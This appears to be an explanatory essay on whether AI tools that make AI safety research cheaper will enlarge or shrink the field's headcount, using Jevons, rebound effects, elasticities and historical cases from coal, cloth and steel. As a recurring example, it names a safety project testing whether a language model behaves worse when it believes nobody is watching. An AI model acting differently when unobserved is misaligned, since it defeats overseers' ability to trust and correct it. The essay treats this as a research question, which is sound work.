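# Does cheaper AI safety research mean more AI safety researchers?

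## What the claim says and who pays for safety research

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended, and to measure and reduce the risks those systems pose. They test models for dangerous abilities, study their internal workings, and try out training methods and safeguards. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, especially the programming, so a given piece of research takes fewer human hours than it did a few years ago. People disagree about whether this will leave the field with more human researchers or fewer, and one side bases its argument on the history of coal.

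In its weak form, the claim is that cheaper safety research leads to more projects, where a project is one fundable piece of research with its own question, staff and budget. In its strong form, the claim is that it leads to more people working full time in the field.

- Before AI tools: 10 projects × 4 researchers each = 40 researchers.
- After AI tools: 15 projects × 2 researchers each = 30 researchers.

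The number of projects has risen by half but headcount has fallen by a quarter, so the weak form of the claim holds but the strong form doesn't. Headcount would rise only if there were more than 20 projects.

People make both forms of the claim about office work in general. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, made the weak one in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog. He predicted that most future AI use will go to things nobody does today, such as software projects that would never have started and contracts that nobody would have reviewed. That prediction is about tasks and could come true with any number of workers. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, goes further. He expects the number of firms and workers in law, accounting and consulting to grow as AI makes their services cheaper, which he calls the "Jevons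 employment effect". Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reported Slok's argument for the magazine *Fortune* and raised the doubt that if clients already buy most of the legal memos they want, AI will do the same work with fewer people.

Roblog's *Jevons only knows*, a blog post about which industries AI might enlarge, sorts them by whether cheaper work creates new demand and whether people still do the work afterwards. Software development meets both conditions. Routine translation meets only the first, since firms will translate far more text once it costs almost nothing but will not need translators to do it. The strong claim about safety research is that it meets both conditions, as software development does.

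### Jevons, rebound and the full Jevons effect

The name comes from the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he warned that coal would become more expensive for British industry as the mines went deeper, though he did not expect it to run out. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to hope, as many of his contemporaries did, that more efficient engines and furnaces would stretch the supply. An industry's coal consumption, he wrote, is the number of plants multiplied by the average amount each one burns. He argued that when blast furnaces need less coal, profits rise and attract capital. The price of pig iron then falls, customers buy more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the efficiency gains save.

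The same multiplication applies to researchers, since headcount is projects times people per project. Jevons himself extended the argument from fuel to workers in *The Coal Question*. He claimed that new machinery puts labourers out of work only temporarily, because demand for the cheaper goods then increases employment. His example was the seamstress, who he thought had often gained from the sewing machine, but he gave no figures.

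Energy economists use a milder term, "rebound", for what usually happens. In *The Rebound Effect*, Sorrell (2007) reviewed more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre and defined rebound as the share of an expected saving that is lost to extra use. For instance, the owner of a more efficient car drives further. With a rebound of 20%, only 80% of the expected saving is achieved. Above 100%, total use rises. Energy economists call this "backfire", and it is the same as the full Jevons effect, in which using an input more efficiently increases total use of it. Sorrell found rebound almost everywhere but did not find that efficiency routinely raises energy use across an economy.

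For safety research, the input is researchers' time. In the example above, AI tools save two researchers per project, so the original ten projects would free 20 people. If the number of projects rises to 15, new work uses half of that saving and only ten people are freed, which is a rebound of 50%. At 20 projects the rebound is 100% and headcount is back where it started. A burst of new safety projects therefore shows only that some rebound exists, which is much less than the strong claim requires.

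### The three kinds of buyer

Whoever pays for safety research is its buyer, and there are three kinds: AI laboratories, philanthropic funders and government institutes.

The laboratories are the companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pay their own employees to do most of their safety research. Managers divide computing time and posts among teams, and safety teams compete with product teams for both. Money is not the only limit on hiring. MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and heard that some larger organisations had room for more staff but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

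A laboratory may also want more safety research at every price because it has become richer or its leaders have become more worried. This is a demand shift, which is different from buying more because the price fell, though the two look alike from outside. If a laboratory doubles its safety staff in a year when its revenue also doubles, that is not evidence of a Jevons effect.

Philanthropic funders that support safety work include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. MATS Research credits their donations with keeping its programmes going. Such funders typically compare proposals from outside groups by how much each project would reduce the risk and whether the applicants can carry it out. A funder's donors or trustees decide how much it spends in total. If that total stays the same when projects become cheaper, the funder has a fixed budget and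 can pay for more projects without spending more. Funders also support people directly through fellowships and training places, so a philanthropist who wants a larger field can pay for more people without commissioning projects.

Government institutes spend public money, usually within a budget and remit that ministers set in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs researchers and funds outside ones through grants. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) draws on internal evidence from AISI to propose how a team there should respond as AI takes over the routine part of research. Under the proposal, the team's own staff would concentrate on framing questions and judging directions. Its grants would go to open-ended technical work and to framing, and it would stop paying for people whose main job is to implement other people's designs. This is one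 person's proposal, not a record of AISI's spending, and Africa has low confidence in parts of it. But it describes a funder that responds to cheaper coding by paying for other kinds of work, a possibility that the comparison with coal leaves out.

None of the three sells safety research to consumers. In the iron trade Jevons described, savings at the furnace lowered the price of iron, and customers bought more of it. Roblog lists passing savings on to customers as one of three conditions for a Jevons effect, alongside the efficiency gain itself and customers who respond strongly to lower prices. When safety research gets cheaper, the saving goes to the buyer, and a fairly small number of managers, grant-makers and officials decide whether to commission more research, spend the saving elsewhere or leave it unspent.

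Laboratories come closest to an exception. According to MATS Research, their safety staff consist of researchers who explore new ideas and engineers who build the results into production models without making them worse at coding or following instructions. A safer model may well sell better, which gives a laboratory a commercial reason to pay for both. But customers pay for the model, and its price would not fall because one study of it cost less.

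### What goes into a project

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model behaves worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching. The work has six tasks. The last column of the table shows which of Africa's four types of alignment research is closest to each task. Alignment research is the part of safety research that deals with whether a system pursues the aims its developers intended.

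| Task | In this project | Nearest type in Africa's scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the question | Deciding that this risk deserves the money more than others do | Strategic judgement |
| Designing the test | Settling what counts as "worse" and what would make a model conclude that it is alone | Formalisation, with some open-ended technical work |
| Coding and running it | Building the scenarios, running them many times, processing the data | Specified execution |
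| Checking | Looking for bugs, bad scoring and scenarios that gave the test away | None of its own |
| Writing | Reporting the result so that others can use it | None of its own |
| Deciding what to do with the result | Delaying a release, changing the training, paying for a follow-up | Strategic judgement |

AI is making some of these tasks cheaper faster than others. Africa says the pace depends on five properties: how easy the output is to verify, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields of knowledge the task combines. On that basis, Africa expected in March 2026 that AI would almost completely automate most execution of specified tasks within six to twelve months. For formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question, Africa forecast roughly a twofold improvement from AI help and no sudden change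 within eighteen months. Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin, so this second forecast rests mainly on conversations with researchers and judgement.

How hard it is to check a project's results depends on what the project produces. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that much empirical alignment work looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. It argues that conceptual work is harder to evaluate because the main method is for humans to think about it, which is a comparatively weak test. An AI system that produces hundreds of conceptual arguments could therefore leave its human readers with more work than before.

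A project has three main costs: salaries, compute (the computing power that runs the models under study and any AI agents that write the code) and review, which is mostly experienced people's time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project costs $400,000, with $240,000 going to researchers' salaries, $100,000 to compute and $60,000 to review. People receive the $300,000 for salaries and review, so the labour share, the fraction of the cost that pays for people, is 75%. If AI agents then take over most of the coding, salaries might fall to $100,000 and compute rise to $120,000, while review stays the same. The project now costs $280,000, 30% less, but payments to people have fallen by nearly half, to $160,000, and the labour share has fallen to 57%. A buyer would need to fund far more than 30% extra projects to keep the same people in work.

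How far the human part shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily AI replaces human hours inside a project when AI becomes relatively cheaper. Steele and Cruz (2026) illustrate this in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* with a firm that makes ten reports from equal amounts of software and analysts' time. Suppose the software becomes twice as effective. If software and analysts are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), the same analysts now produce about 13.3 reports, because their hours limit output. If the two are easy to swap (σ = 5), output reaches about 14.8, and the firm depends much less on its analysts. Steele and Cruz conclude that a Jevons effect on jobs requires both a low σ and customers who respond strongly to price.

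In safety research, σ probably differs by task. It is high for coding to a clear specification and low for deciding whether a result justifies delaying a release, at least while buyers want a human to be accountable for that decision.

### The positions in dispute

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage increase in projects commissioned when the cost of a project falls by 1%. Saturation is the point at which further projects are not worth commissioning even at a much lower cost. Sorrell expects saturation to limit rebound in home heating, because a household whose rooms are already warm enough has little use for more heat.

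People who disagree about the future headcount of the field hold one or more of these positions:

- Cheaper research will make so many more projects worth paying for that buyers end up employing more researchers than before.
- Budgets will stay roughly fixed, so buyers will get more projects for the same money while a growing part of that money goes to compute.
- The questions worth paying for will run out, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso implied when he left his safety job seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work, a conclusion that Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* disputes.
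- Senior researchers are too scarce to supervise many more people, as MATS Research concluded from its interviews, so headcount will grow slowly even where money is plentiful.
- AI will replace researchers at every level, which the speaker in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* sets as a goal, at the standard of top human experts, because humans are slow and there are not many of them.
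- Cheap execution will raise the value of people who can choose good directions and lower the value of people who only implement, as Africa argues, so the field will want different researchers whatever happens to their number.

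## When cheaper research raises headcount

The number of people a buyer employs on safety research depends on how much it spends, what fraction of that goes to people, and what each person costs:

headcount = spending × labour share ÷ wage

By definition, headcount equals research spending times the labour share, divided by the average wage. Since AI tools lower the labour share, headcount at a given wage rises only if spending grows enough to make up for it.

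### One project before and after AI tools

In a hypothetical example, a project needs ten researcher-months at $25,000 each, plus $100,000 of compute. It costs $350,000, of which $250,000 pays researchers, so labour's share of the cost is 71%. A budget of $35m funds 100 such projects and 1,000 researcher-months, enough to employ about 83 people for a year.

AI tools now halve the human time the project needs. The experiments need as much compute as before, and the team spends $25,000 on the AI that writes its code. The project costs $250,000, half of which goes to people. The effect on headcount depends on how the buyer responds.

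| Buyer's response | Projects | Spending | Researcher-months | Implied ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the tools | 100 | $35m | 1,000 | – |
| Budget stays at $35m | 140 | $35m | 700 | 1 |
| Only 120 projects are worth doing | 120 | $30m | 600 | 0.5 |
| Headcount breaks even | 200 | $50m | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| Buyer responds strongly | 274 | $68.6m | 1,372 | 3 |

With a fixed budget, the buyer gets 40 extra projects, which use 200 of the 500 researcher-months that the tools saved on the original 100 projects. The rebound is therefore 40%, and headcount falls by 30%. The identity gives the same answer, since spending and the wage are unchanged and the labour share falls from 71% to 50%.

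The third row shows saturation. The budget would cover 140 projects at $250,000 each, but the buyer can find only 120 worth that price, so it commissions those and has $5m left over. When a buyer faces limits on both its budget and the supply of good projects, the tighter limit determines how many it commissions.

To keep funding 1,000 researcher-months of work, the buyer has to commission 200 projects and spend $50m, 43% more than before. The number of projects has to double when the cost of each falls by a factor of 1.4, which requires an ε of about 2.1, because 1.4 to the power of 2.1 is roughly 2. If ε is 3, the buyer commissions 1.4³ times as many projects as before, or 274. Headcount then grows by 37%, and spending nearly doubles.

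### If tools save human hours

To find the general condition, suppose tools cut the human time in every project by 1% and change nothing else about the project. Let *s* be the labour share.

1. The salary bill falls by 1%, so the cost of the whole project falls by *s*%.
2. Buyers respond by commissioning about ε × *s*% more projects.
3. Each project needs 1% less human time.
4. Headcount therefore changes by about (ε × *s* − 1)%.

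It rises only if ε × *s* is greater than 1, or in other words if

ε > 1 ÷ labour share.

In the example, the labour share starts at 71%, so the first small saving raises headcount if ε is above 1.4. For the whole change to raise headcount, ε must be above 2.1. The labour share shrinks as the tools save more hours, which alone would raise the threshold to about 1.6. The $25,000 of AI use raises it further, to 2.1, because it cancels part of the saving and leaves the buyer with a smaller price cut.

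If salaries are the only cost, with no compute or AI bill, the cost of a project falls from $250,000 to $125,000. A $25m budget then buys 200 projects instead of 100, and the buyer employs 1,000 researcher-months before and after. The labour share is 100%, so the threshold is exactly 1. A fixed budget also has an ε of exactly 1, because halving the cost of a project doubles the number of projects.

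Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, considers an industry whose only cost is labour. Employment equals the quantity customers want divided by output per worker, so higher productivity raises employment only if ε, the price elasticity of demand, is greater than 1. Imas and Shukla (2026), in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, apply the same threshold to AI. In their example, a firm's ten workers each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. The usual threshold of 1 is too low for safety research because part of the money goes to compute, so a buyer with an ε of 1.3 would still employ fewer researchers.

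The threshold also rises as tools improve. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10%. Discussing this remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans points out that if this happened to lawyers, there might instead be less legal work, and so fewer lawyers. In the safety example, suppose tools cut the human time from ten months to one and still cost $5,000 for each month they save. A project now costs $170,000. Keeping everyone in work takes 1,000 projects and $170m, which needs an ε of about 3.2. The labour share is then 15%, so keeping everyone in work after any further saving of hours would need an ε of nearly 7.

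So far the compute for each project has stayed the same. Teams may have some choice about that. With cheaper human effort they could design their experiments more carefully and run fewer of them, in which case buyers would move money from compute to people and headcount could hold up at a lower ε. What matters here is a second elasticity of substitution, between researchers' work and the compute for their experiments. Call it σ_c, to keep it apart from σ, which concerns AI and human hours. The threshold becomes

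ε > (1 − (1 − *s*) × σ_c) ÷ *s*,

which is the earlier condition again when σ_c is zero. It follows from a standard formula in Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, a set of lecture notes for a course at MIT, if one treats a tool that makes every hour more productive as a cut in the price of labour.

Economists have only weak estimates of σ_c. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to people. One model gave 2.58, meaning that laboratories can easily substitute between compute and people. A second model, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the laboratories' largest AI models, gave −0.10, which is indistinguishable from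 zero.

With the first estimate, the example's threshold for ε falls to about 0.4, so headcount would rise even on a fixed budget. With the second, it stays at 1.4. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. They had 27 observations, their staff numbers include people who do no research, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Their results depend too much on the choice of model to settle the question for safety teams, but they do show that the example's assumption of a fixed amount of compute matters.

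### If AI becomes a cheaper input

The calculation above starts with a tool that removes a given number of hours. Often, though, teams already have the AI system, its price falls, and they decide how much more of it to use in place of people. Economists have a condition for when this raises headcount, named after Alfred Marshall and John Hicks, which Angrist states for capital and labour in general. The version here, for safety research, treats compute and AI use as one input that makes up the rest of a project's cost, a share of 1 − *s*. Suppose the price of that input falls by 1%.

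1. The project's cost falls by (1 − *s*)%, so buyers commission about ε × (1 − *s*)% more projects. Economists call this the scale effect.
2. Teams use more AI and fewer hours. By the definition of σ, the ratio of AI to hours rises by σ%. If the project is to remain the same size, its human hours have to fall by σ × (1 − *s*)%. This is the substitution effect.
3. Headcount changes by the difference, (1 − *s*) × (ε − σ)%.

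It rises only if

ε > σ.

Chirinko and Mallick (2006) showed in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* that Hicks's derivation contained a slip. Angrist starts from the firm's cost function and doesn't rely on Hicks's derivation.

If the price of compute and AI use falls by a further 10% for the buyer with a fixed budget, 140 projects and 700 researcher-months, projects become 5% cheaper, because the labour share is 50%. If σ is 0.5, headcount rises by about 2.5%, to roughly 718 researcher-months. If σ is 2, it falls by about 5%, to 665. Headcount can rise in the first case, even though the labour-share condition allowed no growth on a fixed budget, because when AI and people are poor substitutes, cheaper AI leaves the buyer with money it can't usefully spend on AI alone, and some of it goes on people.

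The labour-share condition applies when a tool does part of the work and the rest of the project goes on as before. The Hicks–Marshall condition applies when the price falls for something that teams already use and can use more of. The arrival of competent coding agents looks more like the first case. A later cut in the cost of running those agents looks more like the second, except where it leads teams to hand over another task.

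Steele and Cruz said that job growth needs price-sensitive customers and a low σ. The Hicks–Marshall condition is more exact. It requires only that ε exceed σ, so an ε of 3 is enough if σ is 2 but too low if σ is 4. σ can also change. Imas and Shukla argue that a firm gains most from automating the last task a person still does, because only then can it save the whole salary. A firm that has automated nineteen of twenty tasks therefore has a strong reason to invest in automating the last. A project's σ could stay low for years while people handle the checking and the judgement, then rise soon after buyers trust AI with both.

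Both conditions assume constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the researchers and twice the compute produce twice the research. This may not hold, because people working at the same time may duplicate one another's work. Whitfill and Wu include a penalty for this in their model. If the penalty is large, doubling the number of projects less than doubles what the buyer learns, so the buyer has less reason to fund more projects. Both conditions also assume that buyers can hire as many researchers as they like at the going wage, which is doubtful for reasons given below.

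### How fast the next project loses value

A safety funder's ε depends on how much each further project would advance its mission, whereas a household buys more of a cheaper good because it enjoys having more.

A funder might rank its possible projects by value, meaning the most it would pay for each, and fund them in order until the next one is worth less than it costs. If projects cost $350,000 each and the funder stops after the 100th, that project must be worth about $350,000. If the cost falls to $250,000, the funder continues down the list, and ε depends on how many more projects are worth at least the new cost. For headcount not to fall, the 200th project must be worth at least $250,000, so the value of the last project funded can fall by no more than 29% when the number of projects doubles. If it falls by half, ε is 1. If it falls by 21%, ε is 3.

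Suppose a buyer wants one model tested for 120 known faults. At $350,000 a test, it pays to test for the 100 faults that worry it most. At $250,000 it pays for all 120 tests, and at $50,000 it still pays for 120, so ε is about 0.5 for the first price cut and zero for the second. *AI Might Not Be Coming For Your Job* (Shih, Bukhari and Park, 2025) gives insulin as an example of the same pattern. Patients need the quantity their bodies require, so a lower price doesn't make more of it useful.

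The other kind is an open-ended question, such as why a model behaves worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Answering it leads researchers to ask whether other models do the same, which part of training produces the behaviour, and whether a fix still works on the next model. The 200th project might therefore be worth nearly as much as the 100th, and ε could be well above 2.

For a whole field, ε can start high and fall later. When research is expensive, funders pay only for the most urgent projects, and many good ones are not quite worth their cost, so a modest price cut gets many of them funded. Once most of the worthwhile projects have funding, a further cut adds few. Suppose the 100th project is worth $350,000, each project is worth $1,000 less than the one before, and the funder can pay for every project worth its cost. The tools again cost $5,000 for each researcher-month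 they save.

| Researcher-months per project | Cost per project | Projects worth doing | Total researcher-months | ε at that cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $350,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 7.5 | $300,000 | 150 | 1,125 | 2.0 |
| 5 | $250,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.25 |
| 2.5 | $200,000 | 250 | 625 | 0.8 |

Headcount rises by an eighth, goes back to where it started, and then falls by more than a third. The funder spends $50m in both the third and fourth rows but gets 50 more projects in the fourth. Headcount is pushed down because ε falls as the list runs out of valuable projects, while the threshold ε has to exceed rises as the labour share shrinks. Bessen proves that ε falls from above 1 to below 1 in this way for several common distributions of value, and uses the result to explain why employment in some manufacturing industries grew for decades and then shrank.

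The table also shows how easily early evidence could mislead people. Someone who observed the field only while human time fell from ten months to 7.5 would see research get cheaper and the number of researchers grow, and might wrongly expect both to continue.

### Senior staff, review, compute and time

In the ε = 3 case, buyers want 274 projects, which would take 1,372 researcher-months at a pay rate of $25,000 a month. If only 1,000 researcher-months are available, buyers compete for them and pay rises to about $30,600 a month. At that rate a project costs $278,000 and buyers want only 200. They now spend $55.6m, about $20m more than at the start, but employ exactly as many people as before. About $5.6m of the additional money goes to higher pay.

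In practice, the supply of researchers is neither unlimited nor fixed, and a large employer has another reason to limit hiring. Angrist explains that an employer who has to offer more to attract new people usually has to pay its existing staff more too. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $25,000 a month and needs to offer $26,000 to get ten more. The new salaries add $260,000 a month and the raises for existing staff add $100,000, so each new researcher in effect costs $36,000 a month. Angrist says such an employer would always like to hire more people at the present wage, and often complains of a labour shortage. A safety team with vacancies may therefore be unable to find enough people, or unwilling to pay what they would cost.

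Researchers are probably scarcest at the senior level, where MATS Research found a shortage. Suppose one of the ten months in the original project was a senior researcher's, and the tools saved only junior time. Each project still needs that senior month, so 100 available senior months allow only 100 projects. Headcount then falls to 500 researcher-months, lower than in the fixed-budget case. Money can't fix this quickly, because either more people have to become senior or each senior researcher has to run more projects at once.

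Human review works in a similar way. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model a worker with limited time who can either do tasks or supervise an AI tool that does them. They argue that the worker's hours and attention, rather than the tool's price, often limit its use. A better tool helps if it gets more done per hour of supervision, but not if it only produces more output to check. If every safety project needs two months of checking that no tool can shorten, each project costs at least $150,000 even with free AI. People have to do that checking, so review limits the number of projects but preserves jobs within each one.

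Hill (2026) argues in *Judgement in the Age of Jev* that what matters in automated evaluation, where a machine scores or checks something, is the total cost of an evaluation that an organisation can use. That includes the price of running the model, but also the cost of assembling the evidence, choosing the criteria and dealing with exceptions. If those other costs make up most of the total, a very cheap model may hardly change how much evaluation anyone buys.

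*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute that runs experiments and the compute that runs AI agents as separate possible bottlenecks in AI research. How serious a shortage would be depends on whether another input can replace the missing compute. A safety team inside a laboratory often has an allocation of experimental compute and cannot buy more. If the allocation supports 100 projects, halving the human time per project means the team still runs 100 projects but needs half the staff.

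Experiments may also become more expensive as models grow. In the data that Whitfill and Wu used, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but the cost of an experiment close to the scale of a laboratory's largest model rose faster than wages. If compute costs in the example doubled to $200,000 while the tools halved the human time, the project would cost $350,000 again. The buyer would order no more projects than before, and because each would need only five researcher-months, headcount would fall to 500. Whether this happens depends on the research topic, since many safety questions don't need the largest models.

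Finally, hiring takes time. Angrist describes constant returns as a stand-in for the long run, when a business has had time to scale up everything it uses. Buyers may not have that much time. In the table of falling values, headcount peaks when a project takes 7.5 researcher-months. If tools cut that to 2.5 months before funders can raise their budgets and teams can recruit and train people, most of the growth never happens. By the time the new staff are ready, buyers want fewer researchers than they employed at the start.

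### Price responses and demand shifts

A buyer who responds to a lower price goes further down the same ranked list, while a demand shift changes the list or the money available to pay for it. Bessen's model also separates the effects of price and income.

Suppose that ε is 1 and the funder's budget doubles to $70m for unrelated reasons in the year the tools arrive. The funder now pays for 280 projects and 1,400 researcher-months. A second funder, whose ε is 3 and whose budget rose only because research became cheaper, would pay for 274 projects and 1,372 researcher-months. The totals are nearly the same, but the tools had opposite effects. Without them, the first funder's $70m would have paid for 2,000 researcher-months, so the tools reduced its total by 600. They increased the second funder's total by 372.

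More capable AI systems also raise new safety questions. These shift the demand for research, because buyers would want them answered even at the old price.

Better research is harder to classify. Gans argues that when AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can focus on the rest and do them better, and that a better service may attract people who previously went without it. If researchers freed from coding choose better questions, each project is worth more to the buyer at any given price. That is a shift in demand, although it comes from the same tools that lower costs. The shift could support headcount even where ε is low, and a calculation based only on cost would miss it.

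### The case for a high ε and the case against

The best argument for a high ε is that many worthwhile safety projects lie just below the funding line and buyers could find the money for them. Hill describes what this unmet demand might look like for automated evaluation. A firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions could check all of them, and could check work in progress as well as the finished product. Similarly, a laboratory that once tested only the final version of a model could test it at every stage of training. Demand for even the checklist of 120 faults would then grow, because the buyer would run it many times. Hill offers this as a hypothesis, without data, and says it would fail where organisations have little unmet demand or where further evaluations add little.

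For ε to exceed 1, cheaper research has to draw money from other uses. The great value of preventing a disaster doesn't make ε high by itself, because funders' budgets are limited. If a funder already has a thousand projects that are each worth far more than $350,000, and can pay for only 100, it will spend the same budget when the cost falls, and ε will be 1. A foundation that compares safety with, say, global health could increase its safety budget. If each dollar now achieves 40% more in safety research and no more in health, the foundation has a reason to move money to safety, and it may move a lot if it regards the two causes as close substitutes.

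That reasoning is weaker for a laboratory, whose main alternative to safety research is product research, because the same coding agents make both cheaper. If product research gains as much as safety research, managers have no new reason to shift money towards safety. If product research gains more, they may shift money away from safety.

Even where demand responds strongly, the growth may come in work that employs few people. Running an automated test at every stage of training is cheap because hardly anyone is involved. If the labour share of such testing is 15%, ε would have to be nearly 7 for further savings to add staff.

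The best argument against a high ε is that buyers mostly wouldn't want many more of the projects that get much cheaper. Africa's forecast was that AI would take over well-specified execution long before it could turn a vague worry into a precise question. Like the checklist, well-specified projects get much cheaper, but the buyer soon has as many as it wants. Additional open-ended projects keep their value, but they need more of the framing and judgement that AI helps with least, so their price falls less. A funder could therefore have a high ε for open-ended projects and get a large price cut on well-specified ones, yet add few researchers for either.

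The number of decisions that research can inform is a further limit. A laboratory releases only so many models, and officials read only so many reports. Hill separates evaluating something from judging which considerations matter and from authorising an action, and argues that making evaluation cheap doesn't make the other two cheap. Results may also overlap, so that each new one adds less information. He cites Kohli (2026), in which nine leading language models judging the same tasks provided about as much information as two independent votes. If the 200th safety study relies on the same models and methods as the first 199, the buyer has less reason to pay for it.

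Some buyers may also want only as much safety research as rules or reputation require. Shih and colleagues put corporate information security in this category, since regulation and common sense require a minimum amount of human work regardless of cost. They offer no data, and safety research is more exploratory than a security programme. Where the comparison holds, cheaper research would barely change the amount these buyers want.

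In the example, a fall in headcount requires far fewer assumptions than growth. With a fixed budget, headcount falls by 30% even without saturation or a shortage of staff. For headcount to grow, ε must be above 2, buyers must spend over 40% more because research became cheaper, and there must be enough researchers to hire. But this conclusion is sensitive to the labour share and to whether teams can cut back on compute when human effort becomes more productive. If they can do so as easily as Whitfill and Wu's first model implies, the same fixed budget would pay for more people.

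## Historical precedents in coal, cloth and banking

People who expect cheaper research to bring more researchers usually cite older industries. British ironmasters learned to use less coal for each ton of iron, American mills came to weave cloth with far less labour, and American banks moved much of their tellers' work to cash machines. For many years, the total amount of coal or labour used did not fall, and it often rose. The important questions for safety research are how much lower prices contributed to this and how long it lasted.

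### Coal and Scottish iron

Jevons took his clearest example from Scotland. Around 1830, Scottish ironmasters began to heat the air they blew into their furnaces, which saved fuel. In *The Coal Question*, he reported that the coal needed for a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its old level, while the ironworks' total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

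The thirtyfold rise in iron output is far more than a full Jevons effect requires. Each ton of iron took a third as much coal, so a threefold rise in output would have kept coal use level. But a lower price is unlikely to explain all of the thirtyfold rise. Even if coal had been the ironmasters' only cost, and they had passed on the whole saving, iron would have become about two-thirds cheaper, and ε would have to be about 3.1 for that price cut alone to multiply sales by 30. The ironmasters also paid for ore, furnaces and labour, so saving fuel lowered the price by less than that. If it halved the price, ε would have to be about 4.9.

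Britain built most of its main railway lines in the same decades, and they needed iron for rails, bridges and engines. Part of that demand would have existed at the old price, so that part counts as a demand shift. But cheap iron also made railways cheaper to build, so the two causes are hard to separate, and Jevons did not estimate how much each contributed.

Without the new furnaces, Scotland's coal use would have grown in step with its iron output. The efficiency gain therefore increased coal use, as Jevons believed, if railways and general industrial growth would have raised output less than tenfold on their own, and held it down if they would have raised output more than tenfold. Jevons's totals don't show which happened. Scottish ironworks may also have taken customers from English and Welsh ones, in which case some of their additional coal replaced coal that other furnaces would have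 burned.

Sorrell's review of the rebound evidence offers some support for Jevons here. Sorrell thought a full Jevons effect was more likely for general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, which producers across the economy adopt and find new uses for, than for single-purpose ones such as insulation. AI is also a general-purpose technology. But most of the new uses for such a technology lie outside any one trade, so AI could increase total research enormously while adding little to safety research.

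Jevons also warned readers not to forget that an improved engine, which saves fuel, costs more to buy and maintain than a simple one. The passage appears in *Quotes, data and comments*, a University of Northern British Columbia page about the book. In the safety example, the corresponding expense is the bill for AI use.

His forecast for coal was poor. He estimated that British consumption was growing by about 3.5% a year and calculated that, at that rate, it would reach some 2,600 million tons in 1961. He thought that impossible and expected rising coal prices to end both the growth and Britain's industrial lead. British output peaked in 1913, at under 300 million tons. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy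 Efficiency* argues that Jevons's chief mistake was to treat industrial energy and coal as the same thing, so he failed to foresee the rise of oil and hydroelectric power.

Industry kept using more energy but eventually used much less coal. The decline in coal is the part researchers have reason to worry about, because it is a case of high σ. If coal corresponds to researchers' time and energy to research, buyers could want more research every year and still stop buying most of it from people.

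### Cotton cloth, steel and cars

The cotton industry bears directly on headcount because its machines saved labour. During the nineteenth century they took over 98% of the labour of weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose, according to an article that the World Economic Forum (2016) published, citing Bessen. Since each yard then took a fiftieth of the labour, mills must have been weaving more than fifty times as many yards.

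Population growth accounts for much of the increase, since the United States had about fourteen times as many people in 1900 as in 1800. If the saving in labour took the whole century and Americans bought all the cloth, mills needed to sell each person only about three and a half times as much to keep weaving jobs level. Rising incomes account for some of that increase per person, and cheaper cloth for the rest. The response to price may still have been large, but it was much smaller than the fiftyfold figure suggests.

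Bessen's own explanation is that ε changed. In *Automation and jobs*, Bessen (2019) used two centuries of data to compare American textiles, steel and cars. When cloth was expensive, people owned little, and each fall in price led them to buy a great deal more. Eventually most people had as much cloth as they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales only a little. Mills kept automating throughout, but the same kind of technical progress that had accompanied growing employment for generations now came with job losses.

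Jobs in American cotton textiles and primary steel grew for a century or more alongside rapid automation before falling sharply, according to Bessen's VoxEU article *Automation and jobs*. Builders and manufacturers buy steel, so the pattern doesn't depend on household demand for clothes. Jobs in car manufacturing followed the same pattern. A family without a car may buy one when the price falls, but a family with a car for every driver has little use for another.

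This is the same rise and fall as in the earlier table of falling project values. Bessen's evidence makes that path more believable for safety research, since three different products followed it. It is weaker evidence for how high the peak would be or when it would come. Bessen also studied industries that grew large, and any such industry will have had an early period of strong demand. Imports also took sales from American textile and steel mills in the later decades, so the job losses don't measure saturation alone.

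The growth in weaving jobs did little for existing handloom weavers. England had roughly 250,000 handloom cotton weavers around 1820 and about 60,000 by 1845, according to Infostart's *A liftesfiútól a junior ügyvédig* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the history of automation. The industry was expanding during this period, but the new jobs were minding power looms, where a handloom weaver's skill was worth little. Safety research could likewise employ more people while many of today's researchers, especially those who mainly implement other people's designs, lose their place in it.

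### Bank tellers and cash machines

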